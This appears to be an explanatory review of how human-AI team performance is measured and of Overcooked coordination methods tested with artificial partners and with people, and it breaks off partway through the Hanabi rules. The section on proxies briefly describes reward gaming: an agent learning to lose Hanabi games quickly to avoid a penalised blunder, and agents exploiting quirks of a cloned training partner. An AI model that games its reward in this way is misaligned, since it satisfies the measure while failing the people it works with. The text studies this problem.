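# Measuring how well humans and AI work together, and training AI on automated substitutes for human scores

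## What a human-AI team score measures and what it costs

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that share a task and depend on each other to do it well. The AI may be the second cook in a video game, a partner in a card game, or a program that advises a moderator on which hotel reviews are fake. Teams can be larger, but most of the measurement problems arise even with a pair.

Building a better AI partner, or choosing between two, requires a measure that rises as the partnership improves. Several such measures exist, and they do not always rise together. *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025) sorts them into individual members' performance, team performance, and members' feelings about the experience. Evaluators can also ask whether the team was worth forming.

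### Scores, ratings and the better member

The *team score* is the result a team achieves on its task, such as soups delivered in Overcooked (a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen), points in Hanabi (a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25), or correct verdicts on hotel reviews. It is mostly objective, but someone has to decide what counts. In a command-and-control exercise that Schelble describes, a team starts with 1,000 points and loses some for its failures, with weights of 393 for alarms, 319 for missed waypoints, 315 for missed photographs and 112 for warnings. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two teams.

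Separately from the team score, researchers use questionnaires to collect a *teamwork rating*, which is a person's judgement of an AI partner. The questions typically cover trust, predictability and whether the person wants to play with that partner again. Some studies also measure workload. In *NestRL* (2026), a study of AI partners that adapt to people, participants filled in the six items of the NASA Task Load Index after each round (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration), then rated how proactive and how adaptive the partner had been. Researchers can also measure preference by having participants choose between partners. In one condition of *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants picked the most popular partner 67% of the time and the least popular 20%.

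A rating of 4 out of 5 for an AI teammate is hard to interpret unless we know what a human teammate would have scored. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) provides that comparison for its three-player games. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) wrote matching versions of two questionnaires for AI and human partners. The first covers how cooperative the partner seemed during one stretch of work, and the second covers whether the person felt part of a team.

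Then there is the comparison with working alone. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, state the strict version in terms of a loss L, a measure of error for which lower is better:

L(team) < min( L(human), L(AI) )

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines *synergy* as a human-AI team performing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and *augmentation* as the weaker achievement of beating the person alone. In one experiment it cites, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The team achieved augmentation but not synergy, since it scored 14 points above people alone but four points below the AI alone. The same experimenters used the same interface for identifying birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people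 alone reached 81% and the team 90%, so the team achieved synergy.

The right test depends on whether the AI could be left to do the job alone. Where law, ethics or safety rules that out, augmentation is the natural standard. Otherwise the standard is synergy, which is harder to meet. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams on average beat the person alone but not the better of the person and the AI. Neither test works for tasks that one player cannot attempt alone. Hanabi needs at least two players, so a Hanabi study can only compare the scores that people reach with different partners.

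Li and Nakahara also measure how much human attention a team needs to reach its score. In their study, an AI agent proposes a chart and an analyst accepts, rejects or changes it. They count the analyst's interventions before the chart is good enough, and they split acceptances by whether the proposal deserved one, which separates blind trust from needless suspicion. They tried the measures on a simulated analyst whose habits they had set themselves, and they say this can show that the measures work but not that the collaboration helps people. How often the simulated team beat both of its members depended on how they defined a good chart. It did so in about 35% of the settings they tried, and in 67% when they gave more weight to the chart's readability and scaling.

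### Policies and expected scores

A *policy* is the rule by which a player chooses its next action from what it has seen. "If you hold an onion and the nearest pot has room, walk to that pot" is part of an Overcooked policy. A person also has a policy, but nobody can write it out.

At each step of these games, every player takes one action and the task returns a *reward*, a number that both players share. In Overcooked, for example, delivering a soup earns a reward whichever cook carries it to the counter. Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust a policy over many steps to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

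The same two players will not get the same total every time, because the cards fall differently and the players may act partly at random. The useful quantity is therefore an average. For a player with policy i and a partner with policy j, over a game of T steps with rewards R(1) to R(T), the *expected team score* is

V(i, j) = E[ R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T) ]

where E stands for the average over all the ways the game could go. Nobody can compute this exactly for a game like Hanabi, so researchers estimate it by playing. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had their Hanabi agents play 125 games per pairing. If 125 games between i and j yielded 2,500 points in all, the estimate of V(i, j) would be 20. When the two seats at the table differ, because one player moves first or works a different part of the kitchen, the usual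 practice is to play both ways round and average V(i, j) with V(j, i).

### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

The cheapest partner for an AI is a copy of itself. *Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, and it produced the famous superhuman players of chess and Go. *Cross-play* means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. Those partners can come from the same training method, run again from a different random starting point, or from other methods altogether. Siu and colleagues give a formula for each, following earlier work by Lucas and Allen. Write A for a training method, i and j for two policies that separate runs of A produce, and k for a policy from some other method:

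Self-play score of A = E[ V(i, i) ]

Cross-play score within A = E[ V(i, j) ]

Cross-play score between A and other methods = E[ V(i, k) ]

An agent's score can vary widely with its partner. One of the Hanabi agents that Siu and colleagues tested averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself, 23.9 with separately trained agents of its own kind, and 13.5 with agents of other kinds.

A toy game shows where such gaps come from. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine two strangers who each pull one of ten identical levers, out of each other's sight. If they pull the same lever they earn 1 point, and otherwise nothing. An agent that trains with its own copy soon settles on some lever, say the third, and from then on scores 1.0 every time. Another training run may settle on the seventh. Each agent is perfect with itself and the two together score zero.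 Suppose that a third run happens to settle on the third lever as well:

| | Agent 1 (lever 3) | Agent 2 (lever 7) | Agent 3 (lever 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 (lever 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to read such a table. With S agents, the table has S entries on the diagonal and S(S − 1) off it. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal entries, here 1, and the cross-play score is the mean of the other entries, here 2/6, or about 0.33. The gap between them, here 0.67, measures how far the agents rely on habits that only their own copies share. With many agents spread evenly over the levers, the cross-play score would fall to about 0.1, the same as pulling levers at random.

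A habit of this sort is a *convention*, an arbitrary shared practice that works only if the partner follows it too. Driving on the left is one. Among human Hanabi players, a hint about a card that the partner has just drawn often means "play it now", although the rules don't give it that meaning. Good human teams rely on conventions, but they become a problem when an agent develops its own and is then paired with someone who doesn't know them.

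Hu and colleagues called the problem of working with a new partner without any practice together *zero-shot coordination*. A small change to the lever game shows what a solution could look like. If one of the ten levers is worth only 0.9 points, a policy trained in self-play will never choose it, because the other nine are worth more. But two strangers who each pick one of those nine will match only one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11, whereas two strangers who both reason that the odd lever is the only one they can single out will score 0.9. Choosing the odd lever is therefore by far the better policy with a stranger, but a developer who ranked policies by self-play score would discard it.

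Cross-play catches this failure only to the extent that the partners are unfamiliar to each other. Most researchers create partners by running one program several times with different random seeds. To test whether this makes the partners different enough, Wolski and colleagues varied details of the program itself to imitate independent developers. In the one game and one method they tried, agents scored about the same with partners from the same version of the program (4.89 on average) as with partners from other versions (4.85). This is reassuring about how the agents would do with unfamiliar software, but it doesn't show how they would do with people.

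### How researchers run a study with people

A test with real people resembles a psychology experiment more than a software benchmark. An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) has to approve the plan before anyone takes part, and participants give informed consent.

The researchers then need participants, and where they recruit them determines whose scores go into the average. Siu and colleagues drew 241 participants from a university subject pool and mailing lists. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, hired 73 people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for money. Attig and colleagues offered course credit to 94 students, whose average age was 23, for their own Hanabi study.

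Few participants know the game, so researchers teach it first. Siu and colleagues showed a video of the rules, then asked questions about pictures of the game in progress and turned away people who got too many wrong. Each remaining participant played four games with one AI partner and four with another. The first game with each partner was practice and did not count. Without practice, a low score might reflect only a person's trouble using the buttons.

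Two further precautions guard against false comparisons. The first is *blinding*, which means not telling participants which AI they are playing with, so that its reputation cannot influence their answers. Siu and colleagues called the partners the first bot and the second bot. Attig and colleagues, who mixed human and AI partners, told participants which were which only after the games but before the questionnaire, so this knowledge could affect the ratings but not the play. The second precaution is random order. People improve with practice and tire over time, so if everyone met the partners in the same sequence, these effects could be mistaken for differences between the partners. Zhang and colleagues also drew each partner at random from eight separately trained agents of its type, so that one lucky training run could not decide the result.

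The questions are mostly *Likert items*, statements that people rate on a scale of agreement. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate "The agent frequently got in my way" from 1 to 5. Siu and colleagues used eight statements, including "I trust the bot to do the right thing", each on a seven-point scale. They added up the answers to six of these to get a single teamwork rating, leaving out the two about how well the person and the bot were playing, which concern skill more than teamwork.

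Pay can be flat or depend on the result. Zhang and colleagues paid everyone $11. Siu and colleagues paid $5 plus $1 for each point of the participant's average score, up to $30, for a session of 30 to 90 minutes. The second scheme gives people a reason to try for a high score, as the AI partner is designed to do.

### The price of a step

The figures from Zhang and colleagues are complete enough to put a price on this. Each of their 73 participants played one episode of 200 steps with each of six AI partners:

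73 people × 6 episodes × 200 steps = 87,600 steps

73 people × $11 = $803

That comes to a little over 0.9 cents per step. The simulator on which the same researchers trained their agents runs at around 30,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor, so it produces 87,600 steps in about three seconds.

If an agent needed a billion training steps and every step involved a person at the same price, training it would cost about $9.2 million. On the simulator, a billion steps take a little over nine hours. Zhang and colleagues used even more, three billion steps per agent, which would cost about $27 million per agent with people. Time is as bad an obstacle as money. The median session lasted 34 minutes, so the whole study took roughly 41 hours of people's time. At that pace, a billion steps would occupy about 235 people full time for a year.

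The $11 in this estimate also paid for the tutorial and the questionnaires, so longer sessions of pure play would cost less per step. But the estimate leaves out the platform's fees, the researchers' wages and the servers. It also assumes that training with people would need as many steps as training in a simulator. A developer paying people would surely look for a cheaper method, or train in simulation first and bring in people only at the end. Even at a tenth of the price, the billion steps would cost nearly a million dollars for one attempt at training one agent, and researchers usually need dozens of attempts.

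V(i, j) is defined for two fixed policies, but people change over time, and a larger budget does not solve this problem. People tire, and an early version of an agent, which acts more or less at random, would tire them quickly. They also learn. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, limit their work to first encounters because people adapt to their partners over time. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found that the typical study gave participants little chance to learn, with a single session, no practice trials, a median of 30 trials, and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Teams did somewhat better in the studies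 that gave such feedback, although the evidence is tentative and no study deliberately varied the feedback. A team score from the first half-hour may therefore understate what the same pair would score after a month.

People also play differently from one another. In a study by Simmons and colleagues, 20 newcomers to a spacecraft-landing game held down the main engine for an average of 562 milliseconds at a time, with a standard deviation between players of 171 milliseconds. The "expected score with people" is therefore an average over many policies, and a partner that suits the average player may suit some players badly.

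### Three uses of a proxy

Because of these costs, researchers use *proxies*, which are automatically computed quantities that stand in for scores or judgements from real people. One example is a cross-play score. Another is the share of an agent's Hanabi turns on which it discards a playable card, if a researcher treats that share as a sign of how much the agent will annoy people. Both are *AI-only metrics* because they come from watching an AI play with other AIs.

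Another kind of proxy comes from *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model on recordings of people to predict what they did next. If people holding an onion at a half-full pot dropped it in 80 times out of 100, a good clone will give that action a probability of about 0.8. When the model acts on its predictions, it becomes a *human proxy*, which can play the person's part in the game at any hour without pay. For conversation, the counterpart is the *simulated user*, a language model that writes the human's side. Neither necessarily behaves much like a real person. A clone learns only from the situations in its recordings, so if those show people playing with people, it has no examples of how people react to an unfamiliar machine.

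A proxy can do three different jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

A proxy can also serve as an agent's training partner. The agent plays billions of steps with the proxy and learns whatever works with it, including ways to exploit quirks that no person has. Simmons and colleagues try to make those quirks more human. Their simulated partners react only after a delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds and miss small changes in speed and tilt, and they play more like the study's 20 volunteers than ordinary agents do. But a training partner should be judged mainly by how well agents trained with it score with people, since resembling people is only a means to that end.

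A human proxy can also serve as a test partner, provided the agents haven't trained with it. A proxy that plays worse or better than people is still useful for this if it ranks the agents in the same order as people would. Zhang and colleagues split a set of human Overcooked recordings in two, trained one clone on each part, and kept the second clone for testing only. For each of the two kitchens in which their human participants later played, the second clone learned from five recordings, each about 1,200 steps long. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), the field increasingly relies on clones like these. Cross-play is still the standard test, and Simmons and colleagues note that hardly anyone has checked its rankings directly against people. They plan to do so with 100 participants, who will each play alone and with four types of agent.

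The third job is to serve as the reward that training maximises. Siu and colleagues' long-term aim is to find AI-only metrics that go with high teamwork ratings, then train agents to score well on them. This is the most demanding of the three jobs. A test partner only has to rank existing agents, but a reward shapes new ones, and training favours whatever raises the number, whether or not people like the result. This can lead to *over-optimisation*, where training keeps raising a proxy after the thing it stands for has stopped improving. The Hanabi data suggest how this could happen. Playing a card that the hints have ruled out is an obvious blunder. Of the eight agents that Siu and colleagues took forward to their human study, one that picks its moves at random was among the two that made this blunder least often. That agent averages about one point out of 25 when playing with a copy of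 itself. Its games end so early that it seldom gets the chance to blunder, and an agent rewarded for avoiding the blunder could learn to lose just as quickly.

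## Overcooked: training with artificial partners and testing with people

Overcooked has become the usual test bed for AI partners that must work with strangers. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination. The research version simplifies the commercial game and first appeared in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019).

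### Five kitchens

The kitchen is a grid. At every step, each cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup they deliver earns the team 20 points, and they repeat this until time runs out.

The difficulty depends on the kitchen, and most studies use the same five. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks often collide. In Coordination Ring they share a narrow loop, so both have to go round in the same direction. Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them round. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room, one better placed for filling the pots and the other for serving. In Forced Coordination one cook has the onions and dishes while the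 other has the pots and the serving counter, so neither can make a soup alone.

Self-play produces poor partners here, although it worked very well in Go. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two tiny games, which show that an agent can safely assume perfect play from an opponent but not from a partner. In the competitive game, the agent plans for an opponent who makes no mistakes and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the opponent does make a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on a partner who makes no mistakes and expects 8 points, but if the partner makes one, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

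Self-play agents developed conventions that people did not share. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the agents used only the top pot, whereas people used both. An agent would wait for the person to collect a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the agents expected traffic to flow only one way along each stretch. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave up and moved.

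### A best response to a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues tried to cure this by putting an imitation of a person into the training. They proceeded as follows:

1. They paid pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play together, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps. After they threw out the very poor games, between 12 and 17 remained for each kitchen.
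2. They split each kitchen's games at random into two sets and trained a behavioural clone on each set, one for training and one for testing.
3. They put the training clone into the game as the second cook and used reinforcement learning to find an agent that scored as highly as possible with it.
4. They measured how that agent scored with the test clone.
5. They measured how it scored with 60 people.

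In the notation of the previous section, step 3 is a search for the policy i that maximises V(i, c), where c is the training clone. Game theorists call such a policy a *best response* to c.

The clones were rough imitations. Because there were so few recordings to learn from, they used 64 hand-picked measurements, such as the distance to the nearest onion, rather than the full state of the game. They still sometimes got stuck repeating a useless action, so the researchers made any clone that had stood in the same spot for three steps act randomly. An agent that started training with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the cooking, so in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, training began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

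When paired with the test clone, the clone-trained agents scored far more than the self-play agents, and they also beat agents from a small population that had trained with one another. The self-play agents struggled to match even a plain clone playing in their place. To see how much higher the scores could go, the researchers trained another set of agents directly on the test clone. These did better still, and the gap between them and the clone-trained agents shows how many points an agent loses by learning from a slightly wrong model of its partner.

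The two clones have to be separate because the agent may learn to exploit a quirk of the training clone, and a test with that same clone would count this as good teamwork. One of the study's experiments shows how large the error could be. The researchers also built a planner that chose its moves by searching ahead, using a clone to predict its partner. It scored well when its partner was the same clone it used for predictions. When it used the training clone for predictions but played with the test clone, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

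Testing with a separate clone reveals only some of these errors, though. Both clones learned from the same pool of players through the same 64 measurements, so they are likely to share many faults. Unlike people, neither clone changes its habits during a game.

In the final step, each of the 60 people played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent had the highest average score in three kitchens and scored about the same as the better of its rivals in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than it had been with the test clone. The researchers attributed the smaller advantage to people adapting to their partners. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. A clone never learns to do that, so testing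 with clones underestimates how well an inflexible agent would do with people.

The human result is also a little fragile. The researchers discarded 41 games, some because the recording was broken and others because the person had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over the population-trained agents remained significant. The simulated and human results also come from slightly different agents, because the researchers later improved the training settings and repeated the simulations but not the study with people.

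### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people is expensive, though it costs far less than having them present for every training step. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) asked whether training could do without the recordings too. They reasoned that a good partner has to cope with people who differ in skill and in how they settle arbitrary choices, such as which way to go round the ring.

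Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, produces both kinds of variation artificially. It starts by training 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random seed, so that they arrive at different conventions. From each of them it keeps three versions: the untrained agent, which acts more or less at random, the agent at the point where it earned half its final score, and the finished agent. This gives a pool P of 96 partners, from hopeless to expert, and the early versions cost nothing extra because the training passes through them anyway. The method then freezes the pool and trains one new agent to do well with all of it:

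choose i to maximise E[ V(i, j) ], with j drawn at random from P

Since the partners are frozen, they cannot learn to accommodate the new agent, and it has to accommodate them.

Before testing with people, Strouse and colleagues tested with artificial partners, which they call a "cheap proxy". These were a cloned human, a varied group of self-play agents and a group of untrained agents, none of which had taken part in training. Fictitious Co-Play beat the alternatives with all three. Including earlier, weaker versions of the training partners mattered most. With the cloned human, the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a variant that trained only with fully trained agents. Training with only four agents and their earlier versions still produced 8.4. Enlarging the pool beyond 32 agents made little difference.

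The study with people recruited 114 participants through Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with partners in random order. After every second game, they said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned $4 plus a bonus of ten cents for every soup. The bonus averaged $6.74, or about 67 soups.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Training with earlier versions of the partners was essential for playing with people too, as the automated test had suggested. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative, though only slightly to the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). The clone-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and split them between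 two clones. That is less than half of what Carroll and colleagues had for most kitchens.

In one comparison, people's preferences showed a difference that their scores did not. People scored about the same with the clone-trained agent as with an agent from a population that had trained together, but they clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003).

The partners in the pool differ in skill and convention but not in preferences, since they all trained for the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a resulting failure in a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. A person decided to cook only tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent kept adding onions, which made the soups worthless. The method also does poorly in Hanabi, as a later section describes.

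*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that deliberately makes the pool more varied by looking for partners with different conventions. In a test of four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring, only with the CoMeDi agent did people score significantly above the average for playing with an expert human (p = 0.045).

### Varying the kitchen

All of these agents trained in the kitchen in which they would later work. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained across many kitchens might be forced to learn the same general habits as people, so that even self-play would do. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the idea. Their program generates kitchens by taking the walls of one of the five standard layouts and scattering the pots, onions, dishes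 and serving counters at random, while making sure that a soup remains possible. It can produce about 10^17 kitchens. An agent then plays with its own copy in a new kitchen each time:

choose i to maximise E[ V(i, i; m) ], with kitchen m drawn at random

Here V(i, i; m) is the self-play score in kitchen m. There is only one policy to train and no pool of partners.

A smaller game in the same study helps show how an agent could learn to work with strangers without ever meeting one. Two agents earn points by standing on opposite green squares, and they can share the squares out in two equally good ways. If the squares never move, agents trained by self-play fail with strangers for the same reason as in the lever game. If the squares and starting positions change every time, a habit like "go up" is useless. The agents presumably learn something like responding to where the squares and the other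 player are, which a stranger can fit in with. The agents trained this way scored 0.931 with strangers in a layout they had never seen, where a perfect player would have scored 0.955.

Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of their agent's training. The agent outscored all its rivals in cross-play in those kitchens, even though the rivals had trained in them. In 100 other kitchens that were new to all the agents, it delivered soups while Fictitious Co-Play scored zero.

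The strongest rival was E3T, a method from 2023. It trains an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and adds a network that predicts the partner's next move. When 80 people played with the agents in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, the order changed. Teams with E3T scored highest, and teams with the cross-environment agent scored lower but still well above those with Fictitious Co-Play. Yet people rated the cross-environment agent above E3T. They found it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. A version with some extra practice in the test kitchen was rated significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01).

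Cross-play ranked the two agents in the same order as the teamwork ratings, but in the opposite order to the team scores. E3T's familiarity with the test kitchens cannot by itself explain the difference, because E3T had the same advantage in cross-play and scored lower. The mix of kitchens may be part of the reason, since the cross-play average covered five and people played in two. Jha and colleagues suggest another reason: an agent that adapts to its partner will also go along with a poor plan, and people make more poor plans than trained agents do. People find it pleasant when an agent gets out of their way, but this does not add to the team's score.

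### Guessing the partner's strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a different approach, TALENTS, which works out during the game what kind of partner it has. A neural network learns from several hundred games played by a varied population of agents. It compresses 50 steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers and uses them to predict what the player will do next. Players with similar strategies get similar numbers. An algorithm sorts these into clusters, 11 of them in one kitchen, and each cluster counts as one type of partner. The network can also generate the actions of a typical member of a cluster, so it supplies the training partners too. During training, the agent is told which type it is facing and learns a response to each.

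Nobody tells it the type in a real game. It starts by giving each of the K types an equal weight. At every step each type predicts the partner's move, and the agent updates the weights in two stages:

u(k) = w(k) × exp(−η × loss(k)), rescaled so that the u's add up to 1

new w(k) = (1 − α) × u(k) + α / K

The loss is small if type k made the partner's actual move likely and large if it didn't, and η sets how quickly the weights change. The agent then plays its response to the type with the most weight. The second line divides a fixed share α of the total weight equally among all types. With α = 0.4, the value used in training, and 11 types, no weight can fall below about 0.036. This minimum helps the agent adapt when a partner changes strategy. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through the game. TALENTS recognised the new partner, while a version without the second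 line kept its old guess and lost points.

The test used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. TALENTS did best in three of the four kitchens when paired with artificial partners not used in training. In the open kitchen it scored 842, against 574 for GAMMA, an earlier method that also generates its partners, and 470 for a plain best response to the whole population. In Forced Coordination the plain best response won, 79 to 57, probably because an agent there scores nothing with an incompetent partner and so learns little from time spent with unusual partners.

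In the study with people, each of 119 participants played a four-minute game with each of the three agents. They scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either alternative, and they rated it above the plain best response on trust and on how smoothly the team worked. The comparison averages over three kitchens, including Forced Coordination, so it does not show whether the reversal in that kitchen carried over to people. The researchers also made the agents slower than in the test with artificial partners, because the game runs at ten steps a second and people manage only three or four actions in that time.

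### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Varying partners and kitchens together failed at first. When Jha and colleagues combined their generated kitchens with E3T's partly random partners, the cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The agent learned much more slowly when both the kitchen and the partner kept changing.

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with *Cross-Environment Co-Play*, which has two training stages. The first trains a set of partners separately, each in self-play across generated kitchens, just as Jha and colleagues trained their agent. The method keeps an early, a middle and a late version of each, as Fictitious Co-Play does. Six such partners give a pool P of 18. In the second stage the pool is frozen, and a new agent learns to do well with all of its members in all kinds of kitchen:

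choose i to maximise E[ V(i, j; m) ], with partner j drawn from P and kitchen m drawn at random

The objective combines the two earlier ones. It reduces to the Fictitious Co-Play objective when there is only one kitchen, and to the cross-environment training objective when the agent's only partner is a copy of itself.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires anticipating its partner's move. Training subtracts a penalty for wrong predictions from the objective above, and cross-play scores were clearly lower without this penalty. As a by-product, the agent seems to learn to estimate its partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier's results for people roughly matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.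 The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation with two partly filled pots, it dropped its onion into the nearest pot if the partner was skilled and could be expected to finish the job. If the partner was weak, it walked to the fuller pot so that at least one soup would get started.

The researchers ran three tests:

- In cross-play, the method had the highest average score in the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them. It also beat cross-environment training in 100 other new kitchens, where the methods that train in a single kitchen failed.
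- With cloned humans in the standard kitchens it again came first. The clones learned from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues had made in 2019.
- With 73 people, in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, teams scored significantly more with it than with any of the other five agents. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way.

The human test compared Cross-Environment Co-Play with Fictitious Co-Play, cross-environment training, CoMeDi and two other methods. It did not include TALENTS or E3T, although E3T had beaten cross-environment training with people the year before. Whether people would score higher with Cross-Environment Co-Play than with TALENTS or E3T is still unknown.

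Choosing the method with the most diverse training pool would have been a mistake in Zhang and colleagues' study. Diversity is the usual explanation for good partners, and it can be measured without people. The study measured how differently the members of each pool act in the same situation. In the two kitchens that people played in, the pool for the study's own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, was the least diverse of the four measured and CoMeDi's was the most diverse, yet people scored more with Cross-Environment Co-Play than with CoMeDi. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent had also trained in many kitchens, which this measure leaves out, so diversity may still help when everything else is equal.

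### How well the cheap tests predicted the human results

The table shows which method came out ahead in each test.

| Method under study | With AI partners | With cloned humans | Team score with people | Ratings or preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone (2019) | no comparable test | the new method | the new method, by less | none reported |
| Fictitious Co-Play (2021) | the new method | the new method | the new method | the new method |
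| Cross-environment training (2025) | the new method | no test | E3T | the new method |
| TALENTS (2025) | the new method, in 3 of 4 kitchens | no test | the new method | the new method |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play (2026) | the new method | the new method | the new method | the new method |

In four of the five studies, the tests with artificial partners picked the method with which people went on to score most. That is a decent record, but it may overstate how well the tests predict results with people. In each of those four studies, the winner was the method that the paper set out to present, and researchers whose method wins in simulation but loses with people have less reason to publish. Strouse and colleagues also used their tests to choose the agents for the human study. This saves money, but it would miss an agent that does badly with artificial partners and well with people.

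Picking the winner is also easier than getting the whole order right, and a developer often has to choose between two slightly different versions of one method. Close comparisons are more informative for that choice than clear ones, and here they are less reassuring. Cross-play ranked cross-environment training and E3T in the opposite order from the team score, and human preferences separated two agents that had tied on deliveries.

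### Partners with human delays

The Overcooked studies above tested with people to show that a method works, not to measure how well one test predicts another. Simmons and colleagues have designed a study to measure this. They object that hardly anyone checks cross-play rankings directly against people. Their study uses their spacecraft-landing game, in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

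Their training partners react late and miss small changes, as people do, and their variety comes from differences in these limitations instead of from unfinished training. A partner also has to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds after each new action before taking the next, and its thresholds for noticing a change in speed or tilt come from experiments on human perception. Each partner has its own values for these limits and learns to fly with them, so it develops the style that works best under those limits.

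These limits bring the partners closer to human play overall, but not on every measure. Simmons and colleagues compared 22 features of play using a distance that is zero when two groups behave identically. Two random halves of their 20 volunteers were 1.19 apart on average, while the partners with human limits were 4.12 from the volunteers and ordinary agents were 7.41. The volunteers tapped the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited partners 1.62 times and the ordinary agents 6.12 times. But the ordinary agents were much closer than the limited partners to people in how often they left all the controls alone. The limited partners also varied less than people in how long they held down the main engine, which is a drawback because the pool is supposed to represent many different people.

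Training with partners that have human limits did not produce a clearly better teammate in cross-play. Averaged over all four groups of test partners, agents trained this way scored 251, against 252 for agents trained with a population of ordinary partners, 244 for an adapted version of Fictitious Co-Play, and 228 for agents that had learned together in pairs. The new agents were the only ones to score more with unfamiliar kinds of partner (267) than with the kind they had trained with (203). Fictitious Co-Play scored 280 with its familiar kind and 233 with the others. The new agents' higher score with unfamiliar partners is weak evidence of robustness, because the partners with human limits were the hardest for every agent to work with. As Simmons and colleagues point out, an agent trained with them was almost certain to do better with other kinds.

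In the planned study, each of the 100 participants will play 20 landings alone, then 20 with each of the four types of agent in random order, and then another 20 alone. This will take about 20 minutes in all. Ten separately trained agents will represent each type. Participants will also rank the agents by preference. The university has approved the plan, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

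Cross-play predicts fairly definitely that, in this study, three of the methods will perform about equally and the pairs that learned together will do worse. If people do clearly better with the agents that trained under human limits, cross-play will have missed the advantage those agents were built to provide. If the three methods do perform about equally, that will count in favour of cross-play, although four types of agent in one game are a small sample for judging a test that the whole field relies on.

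## Hanabi in 2021: two AI partners with similar scores, one clearly preferred

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference between people's scores with two AI partners, yet people strongly preferred one of them. In most of the Overcooked studies that asked for ratings, by contrast, people most liked the agent they scored highest with.

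### The rules and one turn

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, starting with the 1 and ending with the 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards facing outwards, and so sees the partner's hand but never their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player spends one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number.
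- **Play.** The player puts down a card. If it is the next card its stack needs, it stays there. If not, the team loses the card and takes a strike.
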